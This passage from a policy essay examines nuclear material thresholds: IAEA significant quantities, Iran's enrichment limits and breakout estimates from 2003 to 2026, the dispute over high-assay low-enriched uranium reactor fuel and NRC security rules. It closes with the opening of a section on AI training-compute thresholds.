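Some specialists who think NRDC was largely right still find the old values useful. *Significant Quantities Rant* (Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper, 2012), a blog post by analysts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, calls the case for lowering the values convincing, "at least in some contexts". It defends the significant quantity as the standard that governments have agreed on and that people can use without first deciding how skilled a particular state or group is.

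They objected to misuse of the significant quantity. A White House blog had described 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, removed from more than ten countries, as enough for 16 bombs. This treats all of the uranium as uranium-235. If the average enrichment was 36 percent, as they assume, the material contained 144 kilograms of uranium-235, or just under six significant quantities. They also convert it to effective kilograms, an older measure that multiplies weight by the square of the enrichment, and get 52, which they call enough for two significant quantities. That last step is questionable because the IAEA counts significant quantities of highly enriched uranium in kilograms of uranium-235, not effective kilograms.

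An agreed number helps inspectors, who have to treat countries alike and compare one year with the next. Agreement is a weaker defence of the number when officials use it to reassure the public. Moore concedes that if the values are so high that a state can divert enough material for a weapon without detection, there is arguably a "hole" in the system. Moore thinks governments should keep evaluating it and adjust the values if the risk becomes too great.

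In a 2016 article in the Nonproliferation Review, which Moore cites, Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko compared the values across materials and argued that the IAEA may be under-regulating some while requiring disproportionately tight accounting for others. The 25-kilogram value for highly enriched uranium is a likely example, because it is stricter for the less enriched material. Adjusting the values in both directions could improve safeguards without multiplying the cost, which is the main objection to the NRDC plan. Governments would still have to reopen values they have left unchanged for decades.

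The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary keeps the significant quantities at 8 and 25 kilograms, and Moore still described those values as current in December 2025. The physical evidence against them has been public since 1994. But the governments that would have to approve lower values would also have to pay for the extra inspections and admit more inspectors to their own plants. At the largest of those plants, instruments already can't meet the detection goal, and lower values would make it even harder to meet.

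## Enrichment limits in the Iran dispute, 2003 to 2026

Most governments have no reason to approach the enrichment limits, but Iran has spent most of the past two decades near one or another of them, while its opponents kept setting new ones. Its case is the clearest example of what happens when a state deliberately approaches a fixed limit.

IAEA inspectors first visited Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in February 2003, some months after an exiled opposition group revealed it. Britain, France and Germany first sought a limit of zero, meaning that Iran would stop enriching altogether, and Iran largely suspended the work until early 2006. When Iran resumed enriching, the IAEA's Board reported the country to the UN Security Council, which ordered a halt to certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when Iran refused, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security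 Council* (2026) recounts. Iran kept installing centrifuges, and by 2009 thousands of them were making uranium enriched to less than 5 percent.

### Nearly 20 percent, and Netanyahu's line

In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 19.75 percent. It said it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. The United States had supplied the reactor in the 1960s, and Argentina had later converted it from weapon-grade fuel to fuel enriched to just under 20 percent. That fuel was running out, and a plan to swap Iranian uranium for foreign-made fuel had recently collapsed. Iran thus had a civilian reason to enrich to the level that American officials had chosen as safe to export, and the product was still legally low-enriched uranium.

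On 27 September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He wanted the world to stop Iran before it had enough uranium enriched to about 20% to make one weapon after further enrichment. He gave no figure in kilograms. The percentages on the drawing confused people because they showed progress towards a bomb, not enrichment. Analysts usually put the line at about 240 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas, which contains about 162 kilograms of uranium.

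Iran never crossed this limit. By November 2013 it had made more than 400 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to nearly 20 percent, but it had converted much of this into a solid oxide and kept the remaining gas below 200 kilograms. The oxide was useful for reactor fuel, but it could not be fed into a centrifuge unless it was first converted back into gas.

Iran stopped enriching to this level under an interim agreement that month. In July 2015 it reached a full agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For 15 years Iran would enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, a level suitable for power-reactor fuel, and hold no more than 300 kilograms of hexafluoride, containing about 203 kilograms of uranium. For ten years it would enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. Hafstad had proposed similar limits on both enrichment and quantity for American exports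 in 1954.

### Why most of the work is done by 20 percent

The quantity limit mattered because so much of the separative work comes early in enrichment. To see how much, suppose a plant splits a mass $F$ of feed into a mass $P$ of product and a mass $W$ of leftovers, with uranium-235 fractions $x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_W$. The separative work is

$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

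$V$ is a standard function that gives the value of a kilogram of uranium at each enrichment, in terms of the work needed to separate it. The masses follow from the fact that no uranium disappears:

$$F = P\,\frac{x_P - x_W}{x_F - x_W}, \qquad W = F - P$$

Take one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is contained in 27.8 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent. To make it from uranium at 20 percent, with leftovers at the natural level of 0.711 percent by weight, a plant needs about 129 kilograms of feed and leaves 101 kilograms. The separative work is

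$$S = 27.8 \times 1.76 + 101 \times 4.87 - 129 \times 0.83 \approx 430 \text{ units}$$

Making the same product from natural uranium, with leftovers at 0.3 percent, takes about 5,360 units. So enriching to 20 percent accounts for 92 percent of the work. The last column of the table is based on a plant that does 4,500 units a year, roughly the capacity of the 5,060 centrifuges that Iran could use under the 2015 agreement.

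| Starting enrichment | Uranium needed (kg) | Work remaining (units) | Share of work already done | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711 percent (natural) | 6,060 | 5,360 | 0 | 14 months |
| 3.67 percent | 840 | 1,460 | 73 percent | 4 months |
| 20 percent | 129 | 430 | 92 percent | 5 weeks |
| 60 percent | 42 | 114 | 98 percent | 9 days |

The last column is a simple version of breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon after deciding to do so. Estimates usually count one significant quantity as enough. Real plants would take longer than the times in the table, because engineers have to reconnect the centrifuges and some uranium-235 stays in the leftover material. Breakout time doesn't include building the weapon, which would take months or longer by most estimates.

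Under the 2015 limits, Iran could hold only about a quarter of the 840 kilograms in the table, so it would have had to make up the rest from natural uranium. On the same assumptions, breakout would have taken just under 12 months, close to the year that American officials were aiming for. With an unlimited stock at the same 3.67 percent, it would have taken four months.

A plant of this size would need five weeks to produce a significant quantity from a large stock enriched to 20 percent, slightly longer than the month in which inspectors hope to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium. Starting from 60 percent, it would need nine days. A state could finish that work between two monthly inspections, and the inspectors' only real warning would be the earlier build-up of the stock.

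### From 3.67 to 60 percent

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the enrichment limits. Iran stayed within them for another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the 300-kilogram stockpile limit and then the 3.67 percent enrichment limit, enriching at first to about 4.5 percent. It announced these steps in advance and offered to reverse them if it got relief from sanctions.

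Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021. That April, days after sabotage at Natanz, it began enriching to 60 percent, saying this was for medical isotopes. In early 2023 inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7 percent at one plant. Iran called this an unintended fluctuation, and the IAEA reported no stock at that level. Iran thus stayed below 90 percent, much as it had earlier kept its enrichment just under 20 percent.

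Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent reached 440.9 kilograms by June 2025, the IAEA estimated. It contains at most about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs but did not mean that Iran had one.

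### The strikes of June 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The Arms Control Association dates a non-compliance finding, over Iran's later refusal of access, to June 2026.

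The United States joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. Later in 2025 the UN sanctions suspended under the 2015 agreement came back into force.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Associated Press lists mainly military targets, but Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the attacks also hit nuclear facilities.

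In June the two sides signed a memorandum to end the war. Its draft text required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to American officials in the Associated Press report *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The effect would depend on the final enrichment level. If Iran diluted the 60 percent stock with natural uranium to 19.75 percent, it would have about 1.4 tonnes of uranium that legally counts as low-enriched. That would still be enough feed for about ten significant quantities, and the plant in the table would need about five weeks to make the first, instead of nine days. Dilution to 3.67 percent would undo much more of the enrichment work and produce almost nine tonnes, about 43 times what the 2015 agreement allowed.

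Neither kind of dilution has been verified. The memorandum allowed 60 days to settle the nuclear programme and sanctions, but within days Iran said it would keep inspectors out of the bombed sites, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The talks stalled. In October both governments were threatening to escalate, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026) still called the war "ongoing". On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal.

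### What inspectors know in late 2026

The 440.9-kilogram figure is still in use, but it is almost 18 months old. The IAEA's estimate is for 13 June 2025, and the agency cannot establish the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The Associated Press reports that the agency has inspected only the Bushehr power station since the June 2025 strikes, while the Arms Control Association describes periodic access to undamaged sites in general.

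Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA noted regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance and asked to check the material there as soon as possible. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) infers that the agency is worried about Iran moving some of its stock to the area of the new enrichment plant. Diplomats told Reuters they think the plant is in the same tunnels, but the IAEA says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

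The separative-work figures show why one undocumented plant worries the agency so much. A plant a tenth the size of the one in the table would need more than 11 years to make a significant quantity from natural uranium, but only about three months from uranium at 60 percent. Bombing the large plants removed most of Iran's known enrichment capacity, but much of that capacity is unnecessary if Iran starts from its stock of 60 percent uranium.

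On 9 September the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia and China, which can veto any action by the Council, voted against. Iran's ambassador to the agency said that safe access to the damaged sites was "materially impossible" after the strikes. In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme and asked the agency to protect Iran's secrets. These concerns are understandable for a country that has been bombed twice, but they do not explain why Iran has also withheld updated reports on its nuclear material.

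### How states get around a red line

The political scientists Altman and Miller published a theory of such lines in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation* (2017), before Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent. They complain that scholars had said almost nothing about the advantages of choosing one line over another. They define a red line as a limit on nuclear capability beyond which a state risks punishment. A state that wants to advance without being punished can look for four weaknesses in the line. The examples below come from cases they cite.

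| Weakness | How a state can exploit it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Pass the line by an amount too small to punish, then repeat | The 2015 agreement put Iran's heavy-water needs at 130 tonnes. In November 2016 Iran had 130.1. |
| Imprecise | Choose the most convenient meaning | Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador told American officials that an untested, unannounced weapon would not count. |
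| Incomplete | Take a route the line does not cover | South Africa called off a nuclear test in 1977 under foreign pressure, then built six weapons without an acknowledged test. |
| Unverifiable | Cross in secret | Syria built a reactor inside a building that disguised its shape. Israel bombed it in 2007. |

An enrichment limit is especially easy to cross gradually because enrichment is measured on a continuous scale. Going from 3.67 to 4.5 percent is a breach, but hardly any government would start a war over it. A ban on all enrichment avoids this problem because any enrichment would violate it. By the time of the 2015 agreement, however, Iran had been enriching for years, and the other governments no longer thought they could get it to stop.

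American experience with reprocessing plants in the 1970s supports the theory. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan not to acquire them, and both backed down. A reprocessing plant is hard to build in steps too small to notice, so the line was clear. But both countries also relied on American protection, which may have mattered more than the clarity of the line.

A plain numerical limit seems to have failed in Pakistan. In September 1984 President Reagan asked Pakistan's leader, Zia ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium above 5 percent. Inspectors had no access to Pakistan's enrichment plant, and within about two years American officials believed that Pakistan had gone well beyond 5 percent. The United States wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan and kept sending aid until 1990. Better verification would have left American officials with fewer excuses for inaction,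 but they already believed that Pakistan had crossed the line and chose not to act. Altman and Miller themselves warn against assuming that when a state crosses a weak line, the weakness is the reason.

Netanyahu's line was fairly easy to verify because inspectors regularly measured the stock, but it was incomplete because it did not cover oxide or the number of centrifuges. Iran stayed under it while installing thousands more centrifuges, which shortened the time it would need to enrich whatever stock it had.

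US President Barack Obama drew his line at an Iranian nuclear weapon, while Netanyahu drew his at the capability to make one. Hymans and Gratias trace this difference to the implicit assumption in Netanyahu's position that having a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is essentially the same as having a bomb. Breakout estimates encourage the same assumption because they cover only the time needed to produce the uranium. But a weapon is much harder to observe than uranium, so Iran might have crossed Obama's line before anyone else knew.

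### Whether the numbers restrained Iran

The best evidence that clear numerical limits can restrain a state comes from 2012 to 2019. Iran kept its stock of gas below the level associated with Netanyahu's line, although it was producing enough to exceed it. It then accepted much tighter limits and kept to those on enrichment for a year after the United States left the agreement. The numerical limits also made it possible to warn other governments. When Iran began to break the limits in 2019, inspectors could report each breach within days, and those governments had six years to respond between the first breach and the bombing.

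But Iran's restraint had several causes. Iran was under heavy sanctions in 2012, it wanted some of the uranium oxide for its reactor, and the 2015 agreement offered it money and trade. Netanyahu's red line may have affected how Iran stored its uranium more than how much it made.

A line may instead show a state how far it can go. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned that by singling out enrichment above 90 percent as the decisive sign, the Obama administration gave the impression that it would tolerate sensitive work short of that, including weapon design. Iran's behaviour after 2021 fits this warning closely. It stopped at 60 percent and collected enough uranium for ten weapons, with 98 percent of the separative work done. Iran may also have stopped there because 60 percent was useful in bargaining, so its choice does not prove that the 90 percent line encouraged it to advance that far.

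Critics of the lines disagree about what to do instead. Lebovic's *Red Lines and Green Lights* (2016) argues that governments concentrated too much on tangible indicators and too little on what Iran wanted. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that governments lose credibility by continually moving their lines. Noronha's *Blocking the Breakout* (2024), written for an American institute that favours a tough policy on Iran, argues that Washington should identify a new line, declare it and enforce it. Lebovic is right that uranium enriched to 60 percent means something different in a country that has decided to build a bomb. But intentions are hard to inspect and can change faster than a stock can grow, so there is good reason to keep limits on the stock as well.

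Noronha's proposal depends on enforcement, which has depended much more on politics than on enrichment limits. The United States restored sanctions in 2018 while Iran was complying with the limits. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent for four years before anyone openly bombed its enrichment plants, and it had not passed any new enrichment level when the attack came in June 2025. Enforcement has also hurt the people who ordered it politically. After the Republicans lost the midterm elections in November 2026, Vice President JD Vance wrote that "the reason we lost is the war".

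On balance, the limits worked fairly well for measuring Iran's progress and as terms for a bargain, but poorly as triggers for punishment. Even measurement depended on Iran's cooperation. Until June 2025, the IAEA could estimate Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. Since the strikes that month, no one outside Iran has been able to say with confidence whether the country is above or below any limit set in kilograms.

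## Reactor fuel just below 20 percent, 2018 to 2026

American reactor companies now want uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, the level Iran reached in 2010. According to Kemp and colleagues, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, urged the government in July 2018 to make more than 100 tons of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) available every year by the late 2020s. By comparison, Iran's whole stock of 60 percent uranium would come to about 1.4 tonnes if diluted to 19.75 percent.

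### Why new reactors need richer fuel

A small core loses a larger share of its neutrons than the core of an ordinary power station, so the usual enrichment of 3 to 5 percent may not keep its chain reaction going. Some of the smallest designs, known as microreactors, cannot start without HALEU.

Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, describe two other kinds of reactor that need it. One kind uses fuel made of coated spheres less than a millimetre across, which can survive the temperatures of a severe accident. These reactors can supply very hot gas or steam to industry. Uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons when the fuel is divided so finely, so the fuel needs higher enrichment. The larger reactors could probably use fuel enriched to less than 10 percent, but the smaller ones could not.

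Fast reactors, the other kind, do not slow their neutrons down, so one fuelled with uranium needs an enrichment above 12 percent.

None of this explains the choice of 19.75 percent in particular. Designers favour it because more uranium-235 almost always makes their job easier, but governments discourage the use of anything at 20 percent or above. Maize, in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*, cites figures from Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists for two planned reactors. Natrium, a 345-megawatt fast reactor from Bill Gates's company TerraPower, would use fuel averaging 18.5 percent, and Oklo's 50-megawatt Aurora would use 19.75 percent.

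The reactors the US government is supporting would have cores holding between several hundred and many thousands of kilograms of HALEU. A typical research reactor exported in the 1950s held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, so a core with 5 tonnes of HALEU would hold about as much uranium as 200 of those reactors.

Public money has paid for much of this. In 2020 Congress told the Department of Energy to share HALEU with private companies, and the department offered up to $4 billion towards two demonstration reactors. Two companies later won $1.8 billion in awards to build HALEU production capacity, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. By July 2026 the department was on its third round of allocations, in which it conditionally committed fuel to a microreactor for the US Air Force and a nuclear-powered NASA mission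 to Mars, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026).

### The argument for a limit of 10 to 12 percent

Kemp and colleagues published their article in Science in June 2024. Kemp's co-authors included Lyman, Richard Garwin, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, and Frank von Hippel, who had long campaigned to remove highly enriched uranium (HEU) from research reactors. Using a simple unclassified formula and published data, they put the lowest practical enrichment for weapons at about 12 percent. They admitted that such a weapon would be large and hard to design, but saw no convincing reason that it couldn't be built.

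They argue that two changes since the 1950s have made this more urgent. Knowledge and software useful for designing weapons have spread around the world, so controlling the material matters more. A single power reactor may also contain enough HALEU for a weapon, unlike the research reactors for which officials set the limit.

Kemp and colleagues wanted designers of power reactors to keep fuel enrichment below 10 to 12 percent, which they thought many designs could do "with only modest economic consequences". If companies went on using more highly enriched fuel, the group wanted the government to put large enough stocks of it in Category I, the top security grade, in which guards are supposed to prevent theft. HALEU can now reach only Category II, in which guards are supposed to detect a theft early.

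Because the decisive evidence is classified, they also asked Congress to order a new study by experts from the weapons laboratories. They wanted an independent body to check the study because the Department of Energy was spending so much on HALEU that it had a conflict of interest.

"The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium" warned, in its most quoted sentence, that countries with free access to HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb". If HALEU is usable in a weapon, that is not far from the IAEA's conversion time of one to three weeks for HEU in unused fuel. But the IAEA's estimate assumes that the state has the rest of the weapon ready. The sentence gives the impression that countries that might buy a reactor are close to that point, and few of them are.

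### Cosgrove and Read's reply

Cosgrove and Read criticized the method first. The formula gives a rough guide to how weapons made of much more highly enriched material perform, but they argue that its simplifications probably fail for HALEU. They applied it to uranium enriched to 6 percent, and it also predicted a large explosion. Yet Kemp and colleagues themselves say that a weapon at around that enrichment would need a prohibitive amount of uranium. The formula alone therefore can't show the enrichment below which uranium stops being practical for weapons.

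This is a serious objection to the 12 percent figure. It is a weaker objection to the broader claim that some uranium below 20 percent is usable, because that claim also rests on what Los Alamos told Hafstad in 1954 and on later testimony by Carson Mark, the laboratory's former chief theorist.

Cosgrove and Read think Kemp and colleagues quoted Mark selectively too. Kemp and colleagues cite his 1984 testimony to Congress for the 10 percent figure. In the fuller version Cosgrove and Read give, Mark said it was "possible on paper to imagine" an explosion at that enrichment, but that the penalties were "quite tremendous" and making a bomb was "far from as easy as some people have sometimes said". He was also willing to consider 50 percent fuel for research reactors, although the hearing was about a proposal for 20 percent.

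The fuller quotations weaken the case for citing Mark in support of a 10 percent limit. He seems to have meant that a weapon became conceivable at about 10 percent, and that the difficulty fell steadily as enrichment rose. But the quotations don't support a 20 percent limit any better. He warned against "blind black and white categorisation" and called HEU "a whole area of different materials", which argues against treating any single percentage as a boundary. He was also discussing reactors that use kilograms of uranium-235 when he accepted 50 percent fuel, and it is hard to know what he would have said about reactors that use tonnes.

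Their third objection was about cost. Kemp and colleagues cite one source for their claim of modest consequences, the proceedings of a workshop on microreactors of roughly 1 to 10 megawatts. According to Cosgrove and Read, its only relevant finding is that such reactors save on fuel by staying below about 10 percent enrichment, because their owners gain little from a longer-lasting core. That finding does not cover fast reactors, which a 12 percent limit would rule out unless they switched to plutonium. Plutonium is a much more attractive weapon material, so the switch could easily create a worse problem.

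Cosgrove and Read also point out that the world already tolerates comparable risks. Plutonium from ordinary power reactors has worked in a test explosion, and governments accept it because eliminating the risk would probably mean giving up uranium-fuelled power. The point about consistency is fair, but most of that plutonium is in used fuel whose high radioactivity protects it, and fresh HALEU fuel has no such protection.

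### The American Nuclear Society's letter

The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents more than 10,000 nuclear scientists and engineers, argued in a September open letter to Science that existing safeguards work. It said research reactors around the world have used HALEU for more than 60 years "with no evidence of attempted diversion or misuse".

No HALEU has been stolen in sixty years, but the stocks were small, and for much of that time many research reactors also held weapon-grade uranium, which a thief would have preferred. The record therefore provides little evidence of what would happen at a site with several tonnes of HALEU.

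The society also accused Kemp and colleagues of calling uranium "weapons-usable" merely because it has a finite critical mass. That is a misreading, since they wrote that finite critical masses start at around 6 percent and put the practical limit at 12. The letter's stronger objection is that making an explosive from some advanced fuels would be extremely complex, and from certain types impossible, because Kemp and colleagues classed fuels by enrichment and quantity and said little about how hard each would be to process.

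Both replies complain that the proposed study assumes its conclusion. Kemp and colleagues wrote that a key outcome "should be to set a new, technically justified, and lower enrichment limit", which does prejudge the result. If the weapons laboratories found that uranium enriched to 19.75 percent was useless for weapons in practice, there would be no reason to lower the limit.

The society's main political objection was that the United States should not redefine weapon-usable uranium on its own. International bodies had agreed on the present definitions, it argued, and a separate American rule would make it harder for the United States and its allies to pursue their common aims. Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel replied in Science in January 2025. According to Maize, they wrote that treaties leave nuclear security to each state, and that the United States had led before, when it first limited HALEU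 exports to less than a weapon's worth.

Each side is right about a different set of rules. The U.S. government can decide on its own how heavily American companies must guard their fuel, but not whether the IAEA should inspect HALEU as direct-use material, because that would change inspections in every country that has some.

### The promised study

The critics Cosgrove and Read called the request for a review reasonable and conceded that nobody can really measure how hard it would be to make a HALEU weapon without classified information.

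The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American nuclear weapons and works against their spread, seemed ready to agree. In a letter sent to Science on 2 January and published by the agency (NNSA, 2025), its head, Jill Hruby, wrote that the NNSA and its laboratories had regularly assessed the risks of HALEU, mostly in classified reports, and that the agency was "finalizing plans to commission a National Academies report". She wrote that reactor type, fuel form and quantity affect the risk, as well as enrichment.

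Hruby left office that month with the change of administration. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, which von Hippel co-founded, said in *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability of High-Assay* that the study was still expected to go ahead. Almost two years later, NNSA does not appear to have announced that the study has begun.

NNSA has meanwhile become a supplier of HALEU. *DNN Sentinel* (2026), the newsletter of its nonproliferation office, describes how the office blends surplus HEU down to HALEU for industry, in an issue about advancing American "energy dominance". The blending improves security because it replaces a more dangerous material with a less dangerous one. But the office now has a programme that depends on HALEU being acceptable, which is the kind of conflict of interest that led Kemp and colleagues to ask for outside review.

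### A Category I quantity

In *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, Lyman (2025) took up the second remedy and proposed a threshold. Using public information and computer codes, he concluded that HALEU containing about 20 kilograms or more of uranium-235 is comparable in attractiveness to Category I amounts of HEU and plutonium, and should have similar protection. He noted that public reports from the American national laboratories describe the direct use of HALEU in weapons as impractical but not impossible.

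Twenty kilograms is four times the Category I limit for HEU, so the proposal does allow for HALEU being a poorer material. This is how it compares with other limits, converted to uranium at 19.75 percent:

| Limit | Uranium-235 (kg) | Uranium at 19.75 percent (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Hafstad's cap for a whole country, 1954 | 6 | 31 |
| Start of Category II | 10 | 51 |
| Lyman's proposed start of Category I | 20 | 101 |
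| IAEA significant quantity | 75 | 380 |

A typical research reactor of the kind exported in the 1950s, with 4 to 6 kilograms of uranium-235, would stay well below Lyman's limit. Nearly every power reactor that runs on HALEU would exceed it, often by a factor of ten or more. In practice, the proposal would restore the distinction between small and large holdings that American rules lost when they dropped Hafstad's cap.

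It also avoids the worst of Cosgrove and Read's objections, because fast reactors could still use their fuel if their owners guarded it. The cost would fall mainly on microreactors. A guard force for a 5-megawatt reactor can't be much smaller than one for a 300-megawatt reactor, and the smaller plant sells far less electricity to pay for it.

### The security rule proposed in June 2026

The NRC (2026) proposed an overhaul of its security rules on 26 June. Most of the changes would loosen requirements. For example, the proposal would drop the minimum of ten armed responders at a nuclear power station and let some owners rely entirely on the police if the Commission approves. The agency expects the changes to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings.

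The passage relevant to HALEU is in the discussion of Part 73, the physical protection regulations, under the heading for Category II and III material. The NRC wrote its Category II rules in 1979. After the September 2001 attacks, it ordered extra security at Category I and III fuel plants, but no Category II fuel plants existed then. The only Category II sites were research and test reactors, which agreed to extra measures individually. The orders therefore do not cover a company that now wants to handle HALEU in bulk at a Category II plant.

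The proposal would fill the gap by rewriting section 73.67(d). Sites with Category II material would have to provide "prompt" rather than "early" detection of theft, though the discussion gives no time for either. They would also have to delay anyone trying to steal material in bulk, provide several layers of defence, and take temporary measures when equipment fails. The Commission could add or remove requirements for a particular site based on its risk. Existing Category II sites would already count as complying.

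HALEU would remain in Category II, whatever the amount. Requiring measures to delay thieves makes sense because HALEU is heavy relative to the uranium-235 it contains. To get 20 kilograms of uranium-235, thieves would have to carry off about 100 kilograms of uranium at 19.75 percent enrichment, plus the other materials in the fuel. But delay only helps if someone arrives in time to stop them, and Category II does not require the close contact with an armed response that Category I does.

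The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) condemns the rule as a whole but calls the HALEU provision a "bright spot", crediting the NRC with recognising that HALEU is more dangerous than people had assumed. The NRC's explanation is more guarded. It cites studies done after 2001 and a changed threat, and mentions HALEU only as an example of a fuel that the new rules should help companies to use. A 2023 NRC information sheet, which Kemp and colleagues quote, went further, referring to a "changing understanding of the risks".

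Other parts of the proposal could undo some of the benefit. A power reactor would be exempt from most of the main security section, 73.55, if its owner showed that attackers could not cause a large release of radioactivity, even with no guards or operators to stop them. Small reactors with very robust fuel are the most likely to pass this test. But the test only addresses sabotage, and a reactor that passes may still contain several hundred kilograms of HALEU worth stealing. Protection against theft at such a site would depend largely on the revised Category II rules.

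The proposal would also let owners wait until they are about to load the reactor to have the full programme for vetting staff in place. They now need it before fuel arrives on site. The NRC reasons that the risks from unused fuel begin to rise only at loading. This makes sense for sabotage and for fuel at 5 percent, but it is nearly backwards for theft of HALEU, which is easiest to carry away before the reactor has made it radioactive. Until loading, the Category II rules would still require some control over access.

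The comment period closed on 27 July. At the start of September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 12 January 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. The NRC had not issued the rule by early December. Companies would have 180 days after publication to comply, so on that schedule the new HALEU requirements would apply from July 2027.

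### When the amounts change and the line does not

Part of the problem with HALEU does not depend on the dispute over 12 percent. Even if Cosgrove and Read are right that nobody could make a practical weapon directly from HALEU, a government with centrifuges could enrich it further. One tonne at 19.75 percent counts as 2.6 significant quantities under the IAEA's rules, but a little more enrichment would turn it into between seven and eight significant quantities of weapon-grade uranium. Inspectors aim to detect diversion of HALEU within a year, but a plant of the size Iran was allowed in 2015 could make the first significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium in about five weeks.

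The IAEA could tolerate a yearly detection goal while HALEU existed in batches of 25 kilograms. With several tonnes at a reactor, that goal looks far too slow for any country that also has an enrichment plant. Better guards would not help, because they work for the government that the inspectors are checking.

To guard against theft, a quantity limit like Lyman's seems a better first step than a lower enrichment limit. If HALEU turns out to be useless to terrorists, companies will have wasted money on guards, and the NRC can relax the rule. A 12 percent limit would be much harder to reverse, because companies would have abandoned their fast reactors or redesigned them for plutonium. Lyman's 20 kilograms comes from one analyst's public calculations, though, and the laboratories could probably produce a better figure if asked.

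There is also a practical reason to settle the matter soon, which is that owners can still plan for stricter security or a different fuel at modest cost while most of these reactors are only designs. More than 15 advanced designs are at some stage of licensing, and nobody knows how many companies will build. The American Nuclear Society's *GAO report analyzes nuclear fuel efforts in national security and commercial sectors* quotes the auditors' finding that commercial demand for HALEU remains "highly uncertain".

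## Training-compute thresholds for AI, 2023 to 2026

The problem with HALEU developed over decades, as companies came to want tonnes of a material whose rules were written for kilograms. AI lawmakers have run into a similar problem within about three years. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government when they were training an AI model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. No model is known to have used that many at the time. The EU and several American states have since put compute thresholds into law, and experts were arguing about whether the thresholds were out of date before most of them took effect.

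### Why lawmakers count operations

An AI language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, chips run text through the model, compare its predictions with the words that came next, and adjust the parameters slightly. They repeat this trillions of times. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s, can do at most about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a week, so a thousand of them running at full speed for a year would do about $10^{25}$.

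In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for regulating AI by training compute. Models trained with more compute have predicted text better, following fairly regular patterns known as scaling laws, and better prediction has tended to bring more abilities, including dangerous ones. A developer can estimate training compute from its plans before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can roughly check the amount without seeing the model's design. Compute is also hard to cheat on, because using less of it with a given training method produces a worse model, whereas a developer could adjust a model's score on a particular test without changing much else.

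Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a compute threshold exempts small laboratories. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of $10^{25}$ operations cost about $7 million, and for $10^{26}$ about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices.

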